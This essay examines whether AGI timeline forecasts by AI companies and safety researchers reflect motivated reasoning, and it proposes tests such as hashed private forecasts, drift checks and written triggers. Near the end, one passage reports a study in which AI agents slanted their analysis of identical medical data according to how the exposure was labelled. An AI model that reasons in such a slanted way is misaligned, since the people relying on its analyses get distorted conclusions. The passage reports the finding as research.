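In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation of Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, gaining about 29 points a year, up from about 15, on a combined score from many tests. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests were.

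METR also guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. We get roughly the same figure by adding 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to 1. But if the speedup were only 1.1, AI would be adding less than 0.1.

The result was about five months ahead of the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029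 at only 50%.

This revision is weaker evidence about the authors' honesty than the earlier ones, because it moved their forecast back to the year in their title and supported their call for a pause. It helps that an outside group, METR, made the measurement. But METR got its data from Anthropic, and the public version of its report left out the evidence that growth in training computation couldn't explain the speedup. Taylor had complained in 2019 about unpublished evidence of this kind, although this time an independent evaluator had seen it.

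In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their faster progress. If he is right, the AI 2027 forecasters were slow to accept evidence that favored their scenario, which is the opposite of what we would expect from motivated reasoning.

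### What company leaders predicted

AI companies have a more obvious interest in early dates. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that matched or exceeded Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on their own for long periods. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said the prediction should have been more precise and had about a 6% chance of coming true.

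As of December 2026, Anthropic's forecast still has a few months to come true. AI has met part of the description, since it can work alone on long software tasks and has solved famous problems in mathematics. Matching Nobel Prize winners in *most* disciplines is a much higher bar. Even the AI 2027 team gives only a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027, although that bar is higher still. Anthropic's date therefore looks somewhat early by its own wording, but probably not by decades.

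Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code. When the six months were up, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, then clarified that it was true on many teams but not everywhere. The critic who compared AI forecasters to Musk thought Amodei was retreating to a claim that was easier to defend.

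If he meant all code, he was wrong. He was much closer to the truth about his own industry than about the rest of the world, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by December 2026. An executive who mostly sees programmers at AI companies could make this mistake without wanting to impress investors, but an investor who took the forecast literally would still have been misled.

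In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, compared a range of forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic. Their errors were small. Someone who heard them predict a thing in six months and expected it in six to 18 would have done pretty well. If we stretch Anthropic's two-year forecast in the same proportion, powerful AI should arrive between 2027 and 2031. (Todd's rule was about shorter forecasts, so this is only a rough guide.)

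### Forecasters with less at stake

If interests were the main source of error, people with little to gain from AI, such as superforecasters, should have been more accurate. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity and nearer events. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert said 3%.

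The institute later checked the forecasts on the shorter-term questions and published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

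The superforecasters had no AI safety agenda to protect, and most had no stake in an AI company, yet they were the furthest off about AI. But participants who worried more about human extinction were not noticeably more or less accurate on the near-term questions as a whole, so we can't use the tournament to decide whose fears to trust.

Todd found a similar order in newer forecasts. The superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, and the experts did better but still underestimated it.

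| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
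| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so it suits him to find that other people expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he judged his own forecasts too slow as well, and had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment so far.

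The last row of the table, like the earlier surveys of machine learning researchers, is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Taylor's charge. The median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was 2054, which was about 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, the critic of deep learning whom Taylor had discussed, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

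METR's measurements show why so many people underestimated AI progress. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in a newer and harder set, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

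A small error in the doubling time soon produces a large error in the forecast. The AI 2027 team estimated 5.5 months until April 2026, when it revised the figure in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Starting from one hour, 20 months of doubling every 5.5 months gives about 12 hours, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 47. Todd made a similar mistake, which an honest person could easily have made. Early in 2025, nobody knew whether the faster growth that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

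The length of task AI can handle also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's figure when the results are cheap and easy to check. The forecaster had expected only about four times. For ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the length is perhaps a half or a third of METR's figure. People who want AGI to look close and people who want it to look distant can therefore each find an estimate that helps them.

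### Right or wrong for other reasons

A skeptic who joined the discussion of Taylor's essay in 2019 returned six years later and wrote, "wow, I was way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic effects. The skeptic now thought AI's promoters had been right that the world was underrating it, "whatever their incentives". The promoters may have been wrong to call it AGI, and some made bad arguments, but listeners who dismissed them because of their incentives would have ended up further from the truth.

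Lifland made this mistake in a more measurable way. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060. He recalls discounting the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought they were biased toward short timelines or selected for having them. He may have been right about the bias, but a year later he admitted he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, and he moved his median to 2050. By mid-2024 it was 2035, partly because he had been spending time with people whose timelines were shorter. He may have been learning from them or conforming, and he doesn't claim to know how much it mattered.

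A good record is also weak evidence that a forecaster is unbiased. Suppose that half of 200 forecasters would predict rapid progress whatever the evidence showed, while the other half follow the evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. If progress is rapid, all 100 biased forecasters are right, but only 70 of the unbiased ones are. A forecaster who was right then has a 59% chance of being biased.

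If progress is slow, all 100 biased forecasters and 30 of the honest ones are wrong, so 77% of those who are wrong are biased. In this example, bias toward early dates is easier to detect when progress is slow. Since 2019 AI has mostly progressed quickly, so anyone who would have predicted rapid progress regardless of the evidence has a good record so far.

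## Tests that can tell motivated timelines from honest ones

A group with a good forecasting record can still be biased, so to find out whether its work has shaped its forecast, we have to look at how its members form and change their views. Several kinds of test can help, but none is conclusive, because an honest group could fail some and a biased group could pass others.

### Before and after joining

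Suppose an empirical laboratory asks all its applicants how many years away AGI is, and asks again a year later. The median falls from 15 years to 8 among those who joined, and from 15 to 11 among similar applicants who didn't. AI also advanced during the year, and the second group's answers suggest that four years of the recruits' seven-year drop would probably have happened anyway. The other three years are associated with joining.

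Sorting is a poor explanation for those three years, because it affects what people believe when they arrive, and both groups started at 15. But the recruits may have learned something at the laboratory. To check, the laboratory can also ask questions that have no bearing on its agenda, such as what a certain model will cost to run next year or how well robots will do on a certain test. Recruits who have learned a lot about AI should become more accurate on these questions too.

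| Main cause | Forecasts before joining | Extra change after joining | Accuracy where the agenda has no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Already suit the agenda | None | No extra improvement |
| Information | Similar to other people's | Wherever the new evidence points | Improves |
| Motivated reasoning | Similar to other people's | Toward the date that suits the agenda | No extra improvement |

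The test is stronger if a theory group runs it too. Good evidence should move the forecasts of everyone who sees it in the same direction, while motives should make theorists' and experimenters' forecasts diverge. If the theory group's recruits shortened their forecasts only from 15 years to 14, each group's recruits would have moved three years in the direction convenient for their group, relative to people who joined neither.

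The comparison can still mislead. Someone whose timeline is already shrinking has more reason to accept a job at an empirical laboratory, so the recruits' timelines might have fallen to 8 years wherever they worked. New staff may also copy their colleagues out of deference, which would look like motivated reasoning because colleagues talk about AGI more than about robot tests.

Assigning people to research groups by lottery would remove the differences between those who join a group and those who don't. Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which Tyler Hubeny and colleagues gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants were more willing to believe statements that flattered their team, such as that Spain has produced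 more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the teams were random, a difference in knowledge couldn't explain this. A research fellowship could take people who are willing to do either theory or experiments, assign them by lottery, and ask for their timelines before and after. This would rule out the possibility that people chose the work because it fit their timelines, though their colleagues could still influence them.

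Organizers can easily miss the chance to run even the simple version. Lenny McCline helped run a weekend retreat where 12 students wrote forecasts of AI progress. Most of them predicted AGI in under 15 years, which McCline attributed largely to a new model from DeepMind. But most were already planning careers in AI safety, and the write-up gives no forecasts from before the weekend. One reader had hoped to attend but had a family event. That reader would have been ideal for comparison, as someone with the same interests who stayed away for an unrelated reason. (The organizers were trying to teach forecasting and had no reason to set up a test for bias.)

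### Predictable drift

A rational forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their forecast on average. If a group puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% but expects next year's news to bring its estimate to 60% on average, it should say 60% now. A group that discounts unwelcome evidence will tend to revise its forecast toward the one it prefers.

To test for drift, an organization can ask its staff every quarter for the probability that AGI will arrive by the same fixed date. Asking for the median number of years until AGI doesn't work, because that number can stay constant while the predicted date moves later. The probability for a fixed date should fall slightly as time passes without AGI. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it comes, a 50% chance that it arrives by a date ten years away should become about 46% after a year without it. The roughly 7% chance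 that AGI would have arrived that year, raising the probability to 100%, balances this decline, so the decline doesn't show a bias toward late dates.

Drift in one group's forecasts is weak evidence of motivation, because the news can favor the same side for years, as it mostly has in AI. So we have to compare the group with other people who saw the same news. Suppose a laboratory's probability of early AGI rises from 40% to 64% over two years, while outsiders go from 40% to 56%. If the laboratory's staff moved the extra eight points because they saw good evidence first, the outsiders should catch up once it is public. If the staff were motivated, the gap should remain or grow. Sorting, in which people join organizations that match their existing views, predicts different starting points but similar drift. When starting points differ, comparing changes in odds works better than comparing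 percentage points, because people who agree about what a piece of evidence means should multiply their odds by the same factor.

A few groups already keep suitable records. AI Futures Project plans quarterly updates, and opened one with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that could serve as a comparison group. Its experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same question about AI's impact on society by 2040 in both the summer of 2025 and 2026.

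The comparison group may be biased too, or slow to update. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, so an honest laboratory's forecasts would have moved away from theirs toward earlier dates.

### How much a forecast should move

The size of revisions can also be revealing. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved that rational people should, on average, change their minds only as much as they become more certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If *p*₀ is the first forecast and *p*_T the last, then

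E[Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²] = E[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*_T(1 − *p*_T)]

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins in turn and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Half the time the first coin lands tails and the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The other half of the time it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the two tosses remove.

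Suppose a laboratory's probability of early AGI rises from 50% to 70%, falls back to 50%, and then does the same again. The movement is 0.16, but the laboratory is no more certain than when it started. If this keeps happening, its staff are overreacting to news. Another laboratory might climb from 50% to 95% in nine equal steps. Its uncertainty falls by about 0.20 with a movement of only 0.02, as we might expect if its staff read everything as confirmation of their existing view.

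But a single smooth climb can be honest. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each quiet day slightly raises his chance of winning, so a rational observer often becomes confident in small steps. As a rule of thumb, they recommend testing only when the total movement is at least 3. A ten-point revision adds 0.01, so an organization would need about 300 of them, preferably on unrelated questions.

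Most people fail this test to some degree. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Much AI news is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, so a laboratory whose forecasts moved 20% too much would be quite ordinary.

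The test therefore gives better evidence of carelessness than of motives. It also can't detect a mistaken revision that starts from exactly 50%. And an organization can pass even if it never reads a certain kind of study, regardless of the results.

Forecasts that consist only of dates need more information. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic it looks, could be very likely for a rational person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. We therefore can't call Kokotajlo's revisions erratic just because his median moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. For dates, the expected squared movement in the mean should equal the expected fall in the variance. If the standard deviation falls from 10 years to 9, the variance falls by 19, which would justify a single move of about 4.4 years. Kokotajlo's distribution ran from 2027 to beyond 2050,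 so shifts of a year or two needn't be a sign of overreaction. (This is only a rough guide, since he reported medians rather than means.)

### The same evidence in either direction

If experimenters criticize a paper that predicts late AGI and theorists praise it, both groups may be protecting their agendas. But people with different beliefs can also reasonably disagree about new evidence. In Suen's model, for example, each side has grounds to think that people who agree with it are better informed. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes the difficulty of telling these explanations apart as a long-running problem for research on motivated reasoning. People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so either the wish or the belief could explain how they judge the evidence.

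Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by making the evidence uninformative. He asked about 1,000 Americans questions such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each person gave a median, a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their median. The message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and they had to judge which. Accurate judgments improved their chance of winning a bonus.

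The test depends on comparing the answer with the person's own median. If someone is 80% sure that the answer is above 40, and thinks the source is equally likely to be truthful or not, they should think it 80% likely that the source is truthful when a message puts the answer above 40, and only 20% likely when a message puts it below. This is correct reasoning, though it would look like favoritism. If their median is 50 and the messages compare the answer with 50, they should trust both messages equally, whatever else they believe.

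In Thaler's experiment, people thought messages on political questions were 9 percentage points more likely to be true when they suited their party than when they didn't. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, people's trust in the messages fell between those two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants a year later and got the same result.

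An AI safety organization could ask about a measurement that an evaluator has made but not yet published, such as how long a task a new model can complete. It couldn't ask about the date of AGI, because nobody knows the answer. Biased experimenters should trust messages more when told that the model did better than they guessed, and biased theorists when told that it did worse. Sorting and inside information shouldn't matter, because each message compares the result with that person's own median guess.

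This test only works if people give honest medians and the organizer correctly guesses which answer they want. The guess is hard for a theory group, which might want slow progress for its research and fast progress for its fundraising. Staff who see what the test is for can also answer 50% every time.

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) wanted a test that used more natural information. They relied on the principle that the order in which a rational person learns things shouldn't affect their final beliefs. In one experiment, people evaluated ballot propositions, and it made no difference whether they learned which party supported a proposition before or after reading the arguments. In another, people were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information,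 people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

So having to defend a position seems to affect how people read the evidence. In an AI safety organization, the people most at risk may be those who write grant proposals and answer critics. They could reduce the risk by reading new results and writing down what they think before anyone asks them to defend the agenda. Merely belonging to a side had no detectable effect here, unlike in Hubeny's experiment, possibly because Hubeny's participants were judging trivia they knew little about.

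An organization can also have its staff rate the methods of a real paper on AI progress, with the results hidden from some of them. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people what they believed about a policy and what they wanted, then had them rate the methods of an invented study. Only some saw its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased ratings. If the organization's staff who see an unwelcome result rate the methods lower than those who don't, the result has influenced their judgment, though a surprising result is sometimes a good reason to suspect the methods.

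These tests don't fully settle the dispute. Asking people separately what they believe and what they want may not show which one influenced the other. Researchers also disagree about what counts as irrational. Some think it reasonable to be harder on evidence that contradicts what one has learned, and others think everyone should judge a study's methods the same way whatever it found. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that experiments can't decide between these standards. Some experiments suggested that clever people process political information in a more biased way, but Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, note that the designs had several limitations, so it isn't clear that they do.

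The definition of a motivated timeline avoids part of this dispute, because it depends only on whether the same people would have given another forecast if they had done other work. But it makes another problem worse, which is that Thaler's test can miss old bias. A theory group might have talked itself down years ago from a forecast of 0.8 to 0.6 and weighed every new result fairly since then. It would pass the test with a forecast that is still too low.

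### Private forecasts with a published hash

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the text can recompute the string, but working backward from the string to the text is practically impossible. A researcher can therefore write down a private forecast, publish its hash now, and reveal the text in two years, when readers can check that the forecast hasn't changed. The text should include a long random number, because otherwise someone could hash "median 2030", "median 2031" and so on until one matched.

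A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wished that people with confidential short timelines would do this. The revealed forecasts would show whether an organization was hiding what its staff believed, for example by telling donors 2030 when its staff privately expected AGI in 2036. But people who have fooled themselves believe their public forecast, so their private forecast should match it. The two should also match for people who are well informed, or who joined because they already agreed. A match is therefore evidence against lying but not against motivated reasoning.

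Somebody could also publish ten hashes and reveal only the forecast that looked best. Each person should therefore post only one hash per date, on a public list, and promise to reveal the forecast behind it. A difference between someone's private and public forecasts isn't always dishonest. *AI 2027* set its scenario in an earlier year than its authors' median forecasts, which they disclosed.

### Outsiders with no stake

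An organization can show outsiders its staff's evidence and see whether they reach the same forecast as the staff. Suppose the staff expect AGI in 8 years and the outsiders expect it in 20. After the outsiders read a file of the staff's best evidence, including unpublished results, they say 12. Differences in information then seem to account for 8 years of the 12-year gap. The other 4 could come from motivated reasoning, from people who already expected AGI soon being more likely to join the staff, or from experience that is hard to put in a file.

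The outsiders' first answer alone wouldn't show whether a timeline is motivated. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Those dates are 14 to 21 years later than Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians that April for a similar milestone. Because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, this gap doesn't measure Kokotajlo and Lifland's bias.

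The staff could also bias the file by choosing its contents, so the outsiders should choose half of them. Outsiders without a financial stake may still want to look sensible to their colleagues.

An AI asked whether a timeline is motivated may also be biased. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) found that AI agents' earlier beliefs affect how they read data. Yang gave four agents invented medical records in which some exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. Although the numbers were identical, the agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure was harmful when it was labeled alcohol, less likely when it was labeled "exposure X", and least likely when it was labeled COVID-19 vaccination.

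Using earlier beliefs isn't necessarily a flaw, and Yang reserves "motivated reasoning" for a slanted process, such as running extra analyses only when a result is unwelcome. Some agents showed signs of this. The differences shrank when Yang's instructions gave the agents less discretion. People could try the same remedy by agreeing on an analysis before they see the results.

### Written triggers

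A trigger is a written statement of what evidence would make a group change its forecast or its work. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that anyone can observe. They suggest that people who planned for long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. When a trigger is met, an honest group should usually change as it said it would, whether its forecast came from sorting or from information, while a motivated group is more likely to find a reason to treat the case as an exception.

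An organization should base its trigger for changing its work on evidence rather than on its own forecast. With the switching costs in the earlier example, a theory group should move to experiments when its probability of early AGI passes 0.76, but a biased group's forecast may never get that high.

A vaguely worded trigger leaves the same loophole. METR measured public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, and at the rate it reports, they would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in under six months. But AI can already do much longer projects when the results are easy to check, so a group could argue either that the trigger has been met or that it hasn't. The group should name the test, the success rate and the person who will decide, preferably an outsider.

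Triggers can expose a bias before the evidence arrives. Suppose a theory group puts *p* at 0.60 and thinks there is an even chance that models will reach 80 hours by next June. If it would raise *p* to 0.75 in that case, it should lower *p* to 0.45 otherwise, so that the average remains 0.60. If it would raise *p* only to 0.65 but still lower it to 0.45, the average is 0.55. Its planned updates are then inconsistent with its current forecast, and they favor the lower *p* that suits theory work.

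A group can defeat the test by choosing triggers that will never be met. It may also have a good reason to ignore a trigger that has been met, since nobody foresees everything. It should then explain the reason publicly and write a new trigger, and we should become more suspicious each time it ignores one.

### A procedure for 20 people

An organization of 20 could run most of these tests in a few hours each quarter. Keeping them short matters because even some AI safety researchers think discussing timelines polarizes people and wastes effort.

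1. Each person privately writes down the probability of AGI by a fixed date, using one definition, and the probability of a fast takeoff. They also answer five questions about AI that will be settled within a year and in which the agenda has no stake. They publish a hash of the answers.
2. The group writes two triggers that would favor its current work and two that would count against it. For each, it states how likely the evidence is, what *p* would become either way, and what work would change.
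3. Applicants answer the same questions before they know whether they have a job. Someone outside the organization keeps the answers until the hiring decision, so that nobody can use them to impress an interviewer.
4. Everyone answers again each quarter, before any discussion. So do former applicants and a few outsiders.
5. Once a quarter, the group picks a new paper about AI progress. Ten people rate its methods with the results hidden and ten with the results visible.
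6. After a year, everyone reveals their forecasts, and an outsider compares them with the public ones and reports on the triggers.

The triggers and the private forecasts are useful in an organization of any size because they don't depend on averages. The other comparisons are much weaker in a small organization. If it hires four people a year and individual changes in timelines have a standard deviation of five years, it would need about 44 recruits, or 11 years of hiring, and 44 other applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-year effect. Even the panel of 49 machine learning researchers was too small for this kind of question. On a ten-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the average rating from the ten people who saw a paper's results would have to differ from the other ten's by about 2.5 points to have the same chance of being detected.

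Thaler's test does better because each person can answer many questions. If the staff's answers were as noisy as those of Thaler's participants, a test of 20 people with ten questions each would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting a 9-point bias. With 20 questions each, the chance would be about nine in ten. But the test would measure only the group's average bias and couldn't show which colleagues were biased. A group with as many people biased toward early AGI as toward late AGI would look unbiased.

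The 20 people also read the same news and talk to one another, so 20 similar revisions may provide little more evidence than one. Even if no bias is detected, their timeline could still be motivated, because the bias might be small or might have affected the forecast before the first round of questions.
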